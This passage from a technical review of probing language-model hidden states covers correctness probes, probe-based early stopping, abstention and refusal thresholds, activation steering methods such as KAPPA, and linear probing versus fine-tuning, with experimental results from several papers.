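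| Probe trained on | Tested on GSM8K | Tested on MATH | Tested on AIME | Tested on KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 (0.05) | 0.80 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.25) | 0.56 (0.10) |
| MATH | 0.83 (0.04) | 0.84 (0.03) | 0.76 (0.28) | 0.63 (0.08) |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 (0.17) | 0.74 (0.19) | 0.81 (0.31) | 0.67 (0.07) |

The probes transferred well between GSM8K and MATH. On AIME, the probe trained on MATH still ranked answers fairly well, but its probabilities were badly calibrated. One likely reason is that the model's intermediate answers were right about 77% of the time on MATH and 35% on AIME, so the probe overestimated how often AIME answers were right. The probe trained on KnowLogic ranked AIME answers about as well as a probe trained on AIME (AUC 0.80), but it had the worst calibration in the table. The AIME test has only 30 problems, so small differences there mean little.

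### Stopping when the answer has settled

A different kind of probe predicts the model's final answer, whether or not that answer is correct. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained such probes on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, two large reasoning models. Linear probes on single tokens did little better than chance, so the researchers used a probe that averages the hidden states at all tokens so far, with learned weights.

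They trained the probes on MMLU exam questions. When DeepSeek-R1 stopped as soon as the probe was 95% confident, it kept 97% of its original accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, stopping at 80% confidence with the same probes also kept 97% of the accuracy and used half as many tokens. (The paper's abstract reports token savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, without stating the thresholds.) Calibration transferred better here than in Zhang and colleagues' harder tests, perhaps because both datasets use four lettered options.

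This method returns the probe's prediction as the answer, so the probe both ends the reasoning and replaces the model's readout. The probe is trained to predict the model's final answers, so it also reproduces the model's errors. On one question about Python, the probe's confidence reached about 90% for an answer that would have been right for an older version of the language. The model later identified the question as being about Python 3 and corrected its answer, and the probe's prediction changed with it. A 90% threshold could have stopped the model before the correction.

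Stopping rules can also work from the text alone. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) interrupted Qwen models after each sentence of reasoning and made them answer immediately. Qwen3-4B changed its answer during the reasoning in only 32% of queries. After its answer last changed, it wrote another 760 tokens on average.

No stopping rule can save all 760, because a change of answer can be identified as the last only after the chain has ended. In multiple-choice and numerical tasks, the forced answers also switched briefly to another answer and back about three times per chain. Accepting a new answer only once it has stayed the same for several sentences in a row can filter out these flips, but it delays the stop. The simple rules that Datta and colleagues tested, including one based on a probe, saved about 500 tokens per query and lowered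 accuracy by 2%. Forcing an answer after every sentence takes extra computation each time, while a probe reuses hidden states the model has already computed.

Cutting every chain at the same fraction of its length is much worse than either approach. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), this rule lowered accuracy on MATH problems from 80% to 57%, while a probe that detected when the model had reached its final guess kept most of the original accuracy.

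None of these probes estimates whether further reasoning would help. Suppose the current answer is right with probability p, continuing would raise that to q, and the extra computation carries a penalty c, measured as a fraction of the value of a right answer. Continuing is worthwhile only if q − p > c. With p = 0.2, q = 0.7 and c = 0.1, the model should continue. If q is only 0.25, it should stop even though its answer is probably wrong. A rule that waits for high confidence uses the most computation on problems like the second, where it would be better to abstain.

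### When silence is better

The value of declining to answer depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points, and silence earns 0. An answer that is right with probability p then earns on average

p − (1 − p) L

This is positive only when p > L / (1 + L). If a mistake is as bad as a right answer is good (L = 1), the software should answer whenever p is above 0.5. With L = 4, the threshold is 0.8, and with L = 99 it is 0.99.

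The rule fails if the probe's probabilities are wrong. Suppose L = 4 and a probe gives 100 answers a probability of 0.9, but only 70 of them are right. The software returns them all and scores 70 − 30 × 4 = −50 points, when abstaining would have scored 0. If another probe gives 100 answers a probability of 0.7 but 90 are right, the software withholds them all and forgoes 90 − 10 × 4 = 50 points. AUC can't reveal either error because it depends only on the order of the scores.

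Calibration alone isn't enough either. If 70% of a model's answers are right, a probe that gives every answer a probability of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. With this probe and L = 4, the model would never answer.

An engineer can correct the probabilities with a few hundred labelled examples from the task, or choose the threshold that earns the most points on them. If the software first selects the best of many samples, the examples should be answers selected the same way. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high, so a probe calibrated on single answers may be overconfident about the ones it selects. A probe can also rank the right answer first but give it a low score. For the question about the B58, the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first with a probability of only 0.465, so a threshold of 0.8 would have withheld the right answer.

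### Predicting errors before they appear

Software can sometimes abstain before the model has finished its answer. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the intermediate layers of six models at the first token of an answer. The classifiers predicted with about 75% accuracy whether the answer would be correct.

On TriviaQA, though, always guessing the more common outcome was right for 57% to 74% of answers, depending on the model. The classifiers that used logit-lens features, such as how uncertain the prediction was at each layer, were right for 73% to 78%, an improvement of between 4 points (Gemma 2 9B) and 19 points (LLaMA 2 13B). For LLaMA 3 8B, asking the model to rate its confidence after answering worked just as well as the classifier (78.9% against 78.2%). For most of the other models, these ratings were much less useful.

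When a probe predicts an error, the software can also search for more information. LLaMA 3 8B answered 71% of the TriviaQA questions correctly on its own and 89% when Liu and colleagues gave it a document containing the answer. An irrelevant document lowered its accuracy to 58%, and one edited to support a wrong answer lowered it to 36%. Searching is therefore better than abstaining only if the search usually finds reliable material.

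### Questions without an answer

Some questions have no knowable answer, for example because they concern the future or rest on a contradiction. About 31% of the 3,369 questions in the SelfAware dataset are unanswerable. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a linear probe at the last token of the prompt distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two kinds) of 97.4%, but the model's behaviour differed greatly from the probe's classifications.

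| Question | Model answered | Model declined | Share declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 1,696 | 641 | 27.4% |
| Unanswerable | 780 | 252 | 24.4% |

The model declined answerable questions slightly more often than unanswerable ones. The counts are approximate because they come from a 3-billion-parameter judge, and only 15 of its labels were checked by hand. Some of the 641 refusals may also have been sensible, since a question can have an answer that the model doesn't know.

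A weak internal signal of unanswerability doesn't explain why the model answered some unanswerable questions. The ones it answered lay slightly further toward the unanswerable side of the hidden-state space than the ones it declined, by about a third of a standard deviation. These measurements are correlational, so they don't show whether the model's representation of answerability has any effect on its decision to decline.

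If the probe decided when to abstain, it would decline nearly all the unanswerable questions and very few of the answerable ones. But part of its success may come from differences in style between the two groups, because SelfAware combines answerable questions from existing question sets with unanswerable ones assembled separately. A classifier that reads only the question might do almost as well, and either could fail on questions from real users.

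An answerability probe also estimates only part of what the abstention rule needs:

P(right answer) = P(answerable) × P(right answer, if answerable)

Suppose a question is answerable with probability 0.95 and, if it is, the model answers correctly with probability 0.8. The model's answer is then correct with probability 0.76. With L = 4, the software should decline, even though the question almost certainly has an answer. A complete policy therefore needs a probe for correctness as well as one for answerability.

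### Refusing harmful requests

A probe used as a safety filter can likewise read either the harmfulness of a request or the model's tendency to refuse it. A probe trained on the model's past refusals learns the tendency, including its mistakes, so it will block harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses and pass harmful ones that the model wrongly answers. To correct those mistakes, the probe must be trained on independent labels of harmfulness and tested on cases where the model's refusals don't match those labels. If the hidden states represent harmfulness even when the model fails to refuse, the filter can base its decision on that representation instead of the model's tendency to refuse.

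The threshold again follows from the costs. If answering a harmful request costs H, refusing a harmless one costs R, and the request is harmful with probability p, refusal has the lower expected cost when

p > R / (R + H)

If a harmful answer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary refusal, the software should refuse once p exceeds 0.1. Calibration matters even more at such a low threshold, because most requests are harmless. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and the filter blocks 95% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it blocks 95 harmful ones and 1,998 harmless ones, so only about 5% of blocked requests are harmful. The same filter would have much higher precision in a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests.

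## Editing the hidden state during inference

A probe can be used outside the model to pick an answer, stop a chain of reasoning or block a response. An engineer can also use the probe's output to edit the hidden state, without changing the weights, so that the later layers and the original head produce the answer the probe decoded. These edits have worked well on some multiple-choice tests but have done little to improve longer answers. Even on multiple-choice questions, the probe's own answer is usually more accurate than the edited model's.

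### Adding the same vector to every input

The simplest edit adds a fixed vector v, scaled by a strength α:

h′ = h + αv

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used this kind of edit in *Inference-Time Intervention* to make a model's answers more truthful. They trained a probe on the output of each attention head to tell true answers from false ones. They then chose the heads with the most accurate probes and shifted those heads' outputs in the "true" direction at every generated token.

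Another method, contrastive activation addition, takes its vector from a difference of means. The researcher runs each question twice, ending once with the letter of the right option and once with the letter of a wrong one, and saves the hidden state at that letter. The vector is the average difference:

v = mean(h_right − h_wrong)

This vector is the same whichever option is right, so it suits changing a behaviour in one direction, such as making a model refuse more often. It is poorly suited to correcting multiple-choice errors, where one question needs a push toward A and the next a push toward C.

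### Making the model's choice follow a probe

Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, developed an edit that depends on the input. Their method, KAPPA, uses two linear probes on the same hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The knowledge probe learns to predict the right answer. The prediction probe learns to predict the option that the model will choose, whether or not it is right. Each probe gives every option a score:

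knowledge scores: W_knowᵀ h + b_know
prediction scores: W_predᵀ h + b_pred

KAPPA finds the state h′ closest to h whose prediction scores equal the original knowledge scores. The solution is

h′ = h + W_pred (W_predᵀ W_pred)⁻¹ (W_knowᵀ h + b_know − b_pred − W_predᵀ h)

The last bracket is the difference between the two sets of scores. The terms before it convert that difference into the shortest change that removes it. The change lies in the directions that the prediction probe uses, so it leaves everything perpendicular to them unchanged.

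Suppose each probe has a single score, with a positive score meaning YES, and there are no biases. Let h = (3, −2), w_pred = (1, 0) and w_know = (0, 1). The prediction score is 3, so the model is about to answer YES. The knowledge score is −2, so the right answer is probably NO. The edit gives

h′ = (3, −2) + (1, 0) × (−2 − 3) = (−2, −2)

Both scores are now −2, and both favour NO. A fixed vector of (−5, 0) would have made the same correction. But if the state had been (3, 2), where both probes favour YES, the fixed vector would have moved it to (−2, 2) and wrongly changed the answer to NO. KAPPA would have moved it to (2, 2), which still gives YES.

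The experiments used much stronger edits than this formula gives. Park and colleagues multiplied the knowledge scores by 30 when they edited one layer and by 10 when they edited several. In the example, a factor of 30 would give (−60, −2). They also repeated the edit at every token the model generated.

KAPPA reads the answer along one set of directions and writes it along another. This matters because writing along the direction a probe reads often has no effect, as Lu and colleagues found with their grammar probe. The prediction probe's directions are a better target because they track the model's choice, but later layers may not use them either.

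### Results on multiple-choice tests

Park and colleagues tested 32 prompt formats for each model and dataset and kept the one whose answers were spread most evenly over the options, to prevent letter preferences from affecting their results. To choose where to edit, they took the layers in which the prediction probe was more than 85% accurate and from these picked one, three or six consecutive layers with the best knowledge probes.

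The next table gives accuracy in percent. GSM8K is multiple-choice here, and the model answers without writing out its working. BBH is a set of reasoning puzzles, and BBQ tests for social bias with questions that often can't be answered from the information given. The fixed vector comes from contrastive activation addition, and the KAPPA column shows the best of the three layer settings.

| Model | Test | Unmodified | Fixed vector | DoLa | KAPPA, best setting | Knowledge probe |
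|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 32.6 | 32.9 | 33.2 | 36.6 | 36.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BBH, algorithmic | 45.1 | 45.1 | 42.4 | 50.1 | 50.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BBH, language | 59.6 | 60.2 | 56.6 | 63.0 | 63.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TruthfulQA | 56.7 | 62.3 | 55.6 | 73.5 | 76.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BBQ, age | 59.9 | 65.8 | 59.6 | 76.8 | 89.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BBQ, religion | 67.6 | 68.8 | 64.9 | 76.5 | 78.1 |
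| Qwen 2.5 7B | GSM8K | 47.8 | 47.7 | 48.1 | 49.6 | 50.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | BBH, algorithmic | 51.0 | 51.2 | 50.4 | 53.6 | 55.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | BBH, language | 61.1 | 61.2 | 61.0 | 63.6 | 66.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | TruthfulQA | 58.8 | 61.1 | 58.5 | 64.1 | 80.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | BBQ, age | 83.2 | 84.3 | 82.9 | 85.5 | 92.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | BBQ, religion | 79.6 | 79.5 | 79.5 | 80.5 | 80.3 |

KAPPA's best setting beats the unmodified model, the fixed vector and DoLa in all 12 rows. But the knowledge probe's answers are at least as accurate as KAPPA's in 11 of them, and KAPPA leads by 0.2 points in the other.

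The best number of layers to edit is also known only after the test. On TruthfulQA, Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.8% when Park and colleagues edited one layer, 73.5% with three and 65.5% with six. On the same test, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 60.6% with one layer edited, slightly below its score with the fixed vector. An engineer would have to choose the number of layers using separate questions, and would probably gain a little less than the table shows.

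On TruthfulQA, the method closed 86% of the gap in accuracy between Llama and the probe, but only 25% for Qwen 2.5 7B. For the larger Qwen3 14B, it closed 43% of the gap, raising accuracy from 71.6% to 77.7%, compared with 85.8% for the probe. The share may be lower for the Qwen models because their later layers partly recompute the choice from information the edit did not change.

On tests of factual knowledge, there was little mismatch to correct: the probe beat the unmodified model by at most 3.4 points on three groups of MMLU subjects, a set of science questions, and a set of biomedical research questions.

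These results lack two important baselines, a rule fitted to the option scores and a classifier given only the text. Choosing a balanced prompt removes much of a model's constant preference for certain option letters, but a fitted rule can also reweight the scores. The text classifier matters most for TruthfulQA, where the right option is often the longest. If the knowledge probe learned cues like length, KAPPA made the model follow them too.

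In slides for the ICML 2026 conference, Park and colleagues attribute the gap to misalignment between the two probes' directions. They report that the directions are nearly perpendicular in later layers, about as far apart as random directions. Across eight tests, the gap tended to be larger when the directions were more misaligned (rank correlation 0.98). But the angle alone doesn't establish a fault. In the worked example, the two directions are exactly perpendicular, and the probes agree on (3, 2) but disagree on (3, −2).

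### New datasets and free text

Probes trained on one dataset were much less useful on another. When Park and colleagues used probes trained on the language part of BBH to edit Llama on GSM8K, the model's agreement with the GSM8K knowledge probe rose by 4.8 points. Probes trained on TruthfulQA raised agreement by 5.7 points on the age questions in BBQ. In both cases, probes trained on the target dataset raised agreement by up to 22 points. The successful transfers were mostly between datasets that require similar skills, and most other combinations gained little.

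Park and colleagues also removed the answer options, let Qwen 2.5 7B answer freely, and edited its hidden state at every token. They reused the probes from the multiple-choice version of each dataset, and a language model judged the answers.

| Test | Unmodified | KAPPA, one layer |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 41.7% | 44.2% |
| BBQ, age | 89.7% | 89.9% |
| GSM8K | 91.6% | 90.7% |

Editing the hidden state helped little on GSM8K, where most of what the model needed was not in that state before it began to write. On the multiple-choice version, where the model had to answer at once, KAPPA added less than 2 points to an accuracy of 47.8%, and the probe reached only 50.3%. In free text, the same model got 91.6% right without any edit, presumably because it could write out its working.

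### A detectable failure that steering did not repair

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tested whether a probe that detects a reasoning failure also provides a way to correct it. Llama 3.1 8B answered medical exam questions with written reasoning, ten times each. Liu labelled a wrong response "overthinking" if the model got the same question right in at least six of the ten attempts. (The definition also requires more than 200 tokens, but nearly all wrong responses were that long.)

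A probe on the last token of the response distinguished overthinking from other wrong responses with 71.6% accuracy. That is a weak signal, since always guessing "other" would be right 66.7% of the time. The abstract calls the 71.6% balanced accuracy, but the results section reports a balanced accuracy of 62.3%. A second probe, which separated overthinking from correct responses, reached 81.5%.

Liu then tried 29 configurations of fixed steering on 1,273 test questions, adding vectors at one or more layers. The vectors came from differences of means or from probe weights. No configuration reliably improved accuracy. Steering away from the average overthinking state, or from the average state of whichever failure the software detected, lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. Steering along the direction shared by all types of failure lowered it by 12.1 points.

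The edits did change the model's behaviour. In three conditions that Liu examined more closely, they changed between 38% and 56% of answers, but they made more answers wrong than they corrected and pushed the model toward one option letter. With the same code, refusals on 50 borderline requests rose from 4 without steering to as many as 9 with it. Each accuracy test had only about a 20% chance of detecting a real effect, so some configuration may still give a small benefit.

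Liu's main explanation is that the failure shares directions with the computation needed to answer correctly. About 88% of the overthinking vector lies along the direction common to all types of failure, whereas the refusal vector is almost perpendicular to it. Removing the overthinking direction from the hidden state lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions had almost no effect on average in a smaller test. Liu acknowledges that correct reasoning may instead need that direction in its own right, and the drop in accuracy fits both explanations. The 88% overlap is weaker evidence, because any two vectors that contrast right responses with wrong ones should overlap considerably.

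Fixed steering could be expected to fail here for two simpler reasons. First, the probes detect that something has gone wrong but don't identify the right option, so steering away from "wrong" would work only if it led the model to find the answer by itself. Second, the signal appears late. Before the model began to write, the overthinking probe's balanced accuracy was only 54.4%, close to chance, so most of what it detects develops along with the mistake.

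An edit that varied with the input did a little better. Liu trained a small neural network f to move overthinking states toward the average correct state, using h′ = h + f(h). This raised accuracy from 66.8% to 69.7%, correcting 140 answers but making 104 correct ones wrong. The failure of the 29 configurations is therefore evidence against fixed vectors, but not against all edits. Liu didn't test KAPPA.

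Sampling ten responses to each question helped more. Accuracy rose by 5.3 points when a correctness probe chose among the responses, and by 7.4 points with a majority vote, which used no probe.

### Less support for one answer, no more for the right one

Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2027), in *Unsure but Certain*, ran a similar test on LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which starts with a masked answer and fills it in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. They added typos to GSM8K problems and trained a probe on the average hidden state of the answer's tokens to predict whether the answer was correct. The probe distinguished correct from incorrect answers better than the model's own confidence did, with an AUC of 0.665 against 0.575.

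With u for the probe's weights, they added αd to each answer token's hidden state, where

d = u / ‖u‖²

Because u · d = 1, this raises the probe's logit by exactly α. A positive α should therefore raise the probe's correctness score for the answer, and it did. But each unit of α lowered the log-probability of the answer the model had already chosen by 0.0016, so even at the highest strength tested, α = 4, that answer's probability fell only to about 0.994 times its original value. The drop was about the same whether the chosen answer was right or wrong, and the right answer did not become detectably more likely.

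When Yadav and colleagues let the model generate new answers to 100 problems under the edit, accuracy did not detectably change either. They argue that the model misreads the corrupted problem while processing the prompt, so editing the answer's hidden states comes too late to correct the misreading. The experiment also tests editing along the direction that a probe reads, which KAPPA avoids. It does not show what a stronger edit would do along the directions that correspond to the model's own choice.

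The probe was more useful without the edit. When the software answered only the highest-scoring half of the problems, scoring them with the probe instead of the model's confidence lowered the error rate from 57.5% to 49.5%.

### The same counting error in different models

*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a single edit can be reused wherever the same error appears, using models that had to count the words in a bracketed list. Several of the models often gave a nearby even number when the true count was odd. Qwen 2.5 32B counted every list of 10 common words correctly but only 5% of lists of 11. When it was wrong, a linear probe on the last layer still recovered the true count 85% of the time.

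The edit acts on the feed-forward part of a late layer, which normally adds a vector m to the hidden state. Ait Hou and colleagues multiplied m by −0.5, so that the layer subtracted half of m instead. They used half of the failures with odd counts to choose the layer, then measured how many failures in the other half the edit repaired.

| Model | Share of failures repaired |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 25% |
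| Qwen 2.5 32B | 20% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 5.5% |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 28% |

Gemma makes the same odd-to-even error as the Qwen models, and a probe can decode its counts about as well, yet the edit barely helped it. Ait Hou and colleagues expected the edit to have almost no effect on Mistral-Small, because its wrong answers were less concentrated on neighbouring numbers, but it benefited the most. Neither the visible error nor a successful probe was enough to predict whether the edit would work.

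These repair rates count only failures, so they don't include the harm to answers that were already right. On Qwen 2.5 32B, the edit corrected 84 wrong answers but made 182 correct answers wrong. Bai and Mehrotra's suppression of late feed-forward blocks had a better trade-off, but in other models. Adding the average difference between hidden states for different counts repaired more failures, including 28% of Gemma's. It also reduced Gemma's accuracy from 100% to 35% on a set of questions that Gemma had answered correctly before the edit.

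Changing the prompt worked far better than any of these edits. When Ait Hou and colleagues prompted the models to list the items before giving the total, Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 2 27B answered at least 98% of questions correctly for both odd and even counts.

### Whether to edit or use the probe's answer

For a single choice from a fixed list, returning the probe's answer is usually better than editing the hidden state. An edit at the last hidden state cannot improve on the probe's answer. If an engineer applies KAPPA there at its original strength, with the head's own rows for the options in place of W_pred, the option logits equal the knowledge scores, so the model picks the same option as the probe.

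When the edit is made at an earlier layer, the model's answer can differ from the probe's because the remaining layers process the edited state. Those layers could improve on the probe's answer by combining it with other evidence, but in the KAPPA experiments they mostly seem to have weakened its effect. After the edit, Llama agreed with the probe on at most 79% of TruthfulQA questions and Qwen 2.5 7B on at most 67%, and both models were less accurate than the probe.

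Instead of editing the hidden state, the software can write the probe's option into the response and let the model continue from there. This is possible even when the model has to continue after making its choice, for example by explaining the answer or calling a tool, where the case for editing seems stronger. It guarantees the choice, but not that the explanation will support it. Park and colleagues did not compare KAPPA with this simpler method.

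Editing has an advantage when there is no single answer token to replace. A tendency to refuse, a tone or a degree of caution affects a whole response, so a probe's output can't replace the text. Liu's refusal test is a small example of an edit that moved such a behaviour in the intended direction. The evidence is much weaker for factual or mathematical answers in free text, since KAPPA gained 2.5 points on TruthfulQA and lost 0.9 on GSM8K.

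A probe that only detects likely errors can't supply the right answer, and steering along its direction didn't produce one in the medical and diffusion experiments. Such a probe is more useful for withholding answers or choosing among samples. If an edit still looks worthwhile, the engineer should restrict it to the task the probe was trained on.

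## Deciding when to retrain the representation

When a better readout or an edit at run time does not correct an error, an engineer can train the weights that produce the hidden state. Training can add information that the state lacks, which no readout can do. But it takes more compute and can change the model's behaviour on inputs unrelated to the error.

### What each approach can fix

| | Readout repair | Retraining the representation |
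|---|---|---|
| What it can fix | Errors on evidence the hidden state already holds | Missing evidence too, and behaviour that runs through a whole response |
| Labelled data | A few dozen examples for a threshold, hundreds or more for a probe | Usually more, and spread over everything the model has to handle |
| Effect on other tasks | None, if the software uses the readout only for its own task | Possible on any task |
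| New kinds of input | Often better, if the pretrained features are good | Often worse, unless the head already fits when training starts |
| Reversal | Delete the readout | Restore the old weights, or switch off a separate LoRA addition |

A readout repair works best when a frozen model's representation already separates right answers from wrong ones. The network processes each example once, and the engineer can then fit as many small readouts as needed on the saved states. Fine-tuning processes every example again on each pass through the data and adds a backward computation about twice as large as the forward one. Ten passes therefore take roughly 30 times as much computation as saving the states. LoRA needs less memory than full fine-tuning but still runs the forward and backward computations.

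Retraining the representation works better than changing the readout when the representation lacks the needed evidence, when the evidence reaches the output in a form that a simple readout can't use, or when the model has to generate free-form text. In Garcia's counting test, for example, applying LoRA to attention did much better than retraining nine output rows.

Retraining can also break readouts that worked before. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that probes fitted to small models fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. The information was still there, since an affine map between old and new hidden states, fitted without labels, restored the probes in all nine cases. An engineer who retrains a model should therefore refit every probe and threshold that depends on it, including any safety monitor.

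### How fine-tuning distorts good features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared two ways of adapting a pretrained image model to a new task. Linear probing fits a new head on frozen features. Full fine-tuning starts from a random head and updates it together with every other weight. To explain why the second method can do worse on unfamiliar images, they analysed a two-layer linear model:

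f(x) = vᵀ B x

B turns the input x into features, and the head v turns the features into an answer. Suppose the input is two numbers and the right answer is their sum, x₁ + x₂. Pretraining has produced the ideal feature, B = (1, 1), so the ideal head is v = 1. Every training example has x₂ = 0, such as (1, 0) with the answer 1. After deployment, the model also receives inputs like (0, 1).

Linear probing changes only v. It finds v = 1 and predicts correctly on both kinds of input. Fine-tuning changes v and B together, but its updates to B are proportional to the training input. Since x₂ is always 0 in training, the second number in B never changes. The first number, b₁, changes until v × b₁ = 1, which many pairs of values satisfy. With very small training steps, v² − b₁² stays constant, so the starting head determines which pair the model reaches.

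| Starting head | Final head | Final features | Answer for (1, 0) | Answer for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | (1.27, 1) | 1 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 2.85 | (0.35, 1) | 1 | 2.85 |
| 1, from linear probing | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

All three models fit the training data perfectly. In the second row, training shrinks the feature weight for the first input and leaves the other weight at 1, so the head is far too large for inputs like (0, 1). Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change feature distortion. In the last row, the head already fits, so the training error is zero and the weights don't change. This is why they propose fitting the head first and then fine-tuning everything.

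Their general result covers models with many features. It assumes that the training inputs miss some directions in the input space, that later inputs include those directions, and that the pretrained features are close to ideal. Under these conditions they derived a minimum error for fine-tuning on the shifted inputs. The minimum grows with the misalignment of the starting head v₀ from the ideal head v*:

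φ² = |(v₀ · v*)² − (v* · v*)²|

Kumar and colleagues' lower bound on fine-tuning's error on shifted inputs holds throughout training, so stopping early doesn't avoid it. As the pretrained features approach the ideal, linear probing's error on shifted inputs becomes negligible compared with fine-tuning's. When the features are imperfect, fine-tuning does better on familiar inputs because it can adapt the features to them. The case for fitting the head first is less complete, because the proof that this avoids distortion covers only perfect features, for which linear probing alone would be enough.

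### Ten tests with unfamiliar images

Kumar and colleagues then compared the methods on real networks, using familiar data to choose all settings. In the table, "head first" means linear probing followed by full fine-tuning. The averages cover six familiar test sets and ten shifted ones.

| Training data → shifted test | Familiar: fine-tuning | Familiar: linear probing | Familiar: head first | Shifted: fine-tuning | Shifted: linear probing | Shifted: head first |
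|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches → photos, clip art and paintings | 84.5% | 89.4% | 91.6% | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| Animals → other subtypes of the same animals | 97.1% | 96.5% | 97.8% | 77.8% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
| Satellite images of North America → Africa and Europe | 56.5% | 49.1% | 51.8% | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10 photos → STL photos | 97.3% | 91.8% | 97.5% | 82.4% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
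| CIFAR-10 photos → a near-copy of CIFAR-10 | 97.3% | 91.8% | 97.5% | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |
| Average over all tests | 85.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |

Linear probing beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted tests and lost on the two that closely copy their training data. The average lead of 7 points is a little misleading, because most of it comes from the sketches and two variants of ImageNet, where linear probing led by 18 to 24 points. On the other five tests it won, it led by 2 to 6 points.

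Fitting the head first gave the best average on both familiar and shifted data, but fine-tuning alone did better on familiar satellite images. Linear probing was slightly ahead on one shifted test (63.2% against 62.3%), though the difference is within the measurement error.

Two further checks support the theory. Fine-tuning still averaged only 61.3%, against 67.1% for linear probing, when the researchers used the shifted test labels to choose when to stop training, which no deployed system could do. With a weaker pretrained model, whose features were further from ideal, fine-tuning scored higher than linear probing on the shifted animal images, 71% to 66%.

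The direct measurement of distortion is less convincing. In the toy model, fine-tuning doesn't move the features of shifted inputs at all outside the training directions. In the real network, it moved the features of shifted images nearly as far as those of familiar animal images (an average distance of 0.0167 versus 0.0188). Fitting the head first reduced both distances to about 0.001, which is a clearer result.

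These training sets had at least 20,000 examples. With very few examples, a frozen network can work better even on familiar data. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which fine-tuning did better on all 11 datasets once there were more than 30 examples per class.

### Later evidence from language models

Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, extended the analysis to Transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They approximated how training changes the features φ of an input x:

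φ_after(x) − φ_before(x) = η Σ_i Θ(x, x_i) V₀ᵀ δ_i

Here η is the learning rate, V₀ is the starting head, and δ_i is the difference between the right answer for training example x_i and the model's predicted probabilities. Θ measures how strongly training on x_i affects the features of x. If the head already fits the training data, δ_i is small and the features change less.

Tomihari and Sato found a second cause. Linear probing makes the head's weights much larger, so a small change in the features produces a large change in the logits. Training can therefore reach the right answers while moving the features less. The larger weights can make the model's probabilities unreliable, but temperature scaling corrects this by dividing all the logits by a fitted constant. Tomihari and Sato tested their explanation on language classification tasks and extended the theory to LoRA.

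Fitting the head first can reduce distortion of the features without making the model more accurate. *Lipsum-FT* (2024) examined CLIP, a model that matches images with text and can supply a starting head from its text component. Fitting the head first reduced distortion, but the model was no more accurate on shifted images than with the other starting heads. Distortion was also about the same for familiar and shifted images, which the theory doesn't predict.

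The same trade-off appears in reward models, which score a language model's responses. They usually consist of a pretrained network with a random new head. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) identifies this head as a source of distortion. Its remedy keeps the original output head attached and trains both heads at once:

total loss = (1 − α) × reward loss + α × text-generation loss

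A network fine-tuned to write text probably doesn't have the best features for scoring it, so *Would I Lie To You?* (2024) suggests changing those features by training some or all of the network, with a penalty that keeps the weights close to their original values.

An engineer repairing a language model can often avoid using a randomly initialized head, because the original head's rows for YES and NO or for the option letters already work on many tasks, as they did in Rastogi's comparison of small heads. None of these studies measured feature distortion in a large language model that keeps its original head, so the size of that risk is unknown.

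### Training a model to keep content decodable

Dingeto reversed the usual approach. Instead of looking for a better readout, he trained the model so that a simple readout would work. The method, RECAP, attaches linear heads to a middle layer and trains them together with the model:

total loss = language-modelling loss + w × head loss

The heads predict chosen facts about the text. Dingeto measured success only with new probes fitted afterwards, because a head and a model could adapt to each other.

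Dingeto first used short artificial stories and read the model's hidden state at a fixed point in the text. The name, place and object came before that point, and the activity and ending came after. New probes decoded the chosen content perfectly in all five runs, and the language-modelling loss rose by only 0.001 nats. The heads never decoded the activity or the ending, because the model had not yet read them. Dingeto calls this a storage gap, to distinguish it from a readout gap, where the state holds the content but the output doesn't convey it. In another set of stories, ordinary probes decoded some details 55% to 72% of the time, while a second model that described the hidden state in words got them right 15% to 26% of the time.

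On Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model, the heads learned to detect which of a chosen set of words had recently appeared. For 64 words, the AUC of new probes rose from 0.77–0.80 to 0.97–0.99. The loss rose by 0.010 nats, too little to distinguish from zero, which corresponds to making the correct next token about 1% less likely. For 512 words, the loss rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, making the correct token 13% to 18% less likely.

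The heads can also reach a low training loss without improving the representation. With 512 mostly rare words, a head did this by always predicting that a word was absent, and new probes showed no improvement. Giving the present and absent cases equal weight solved the problem.

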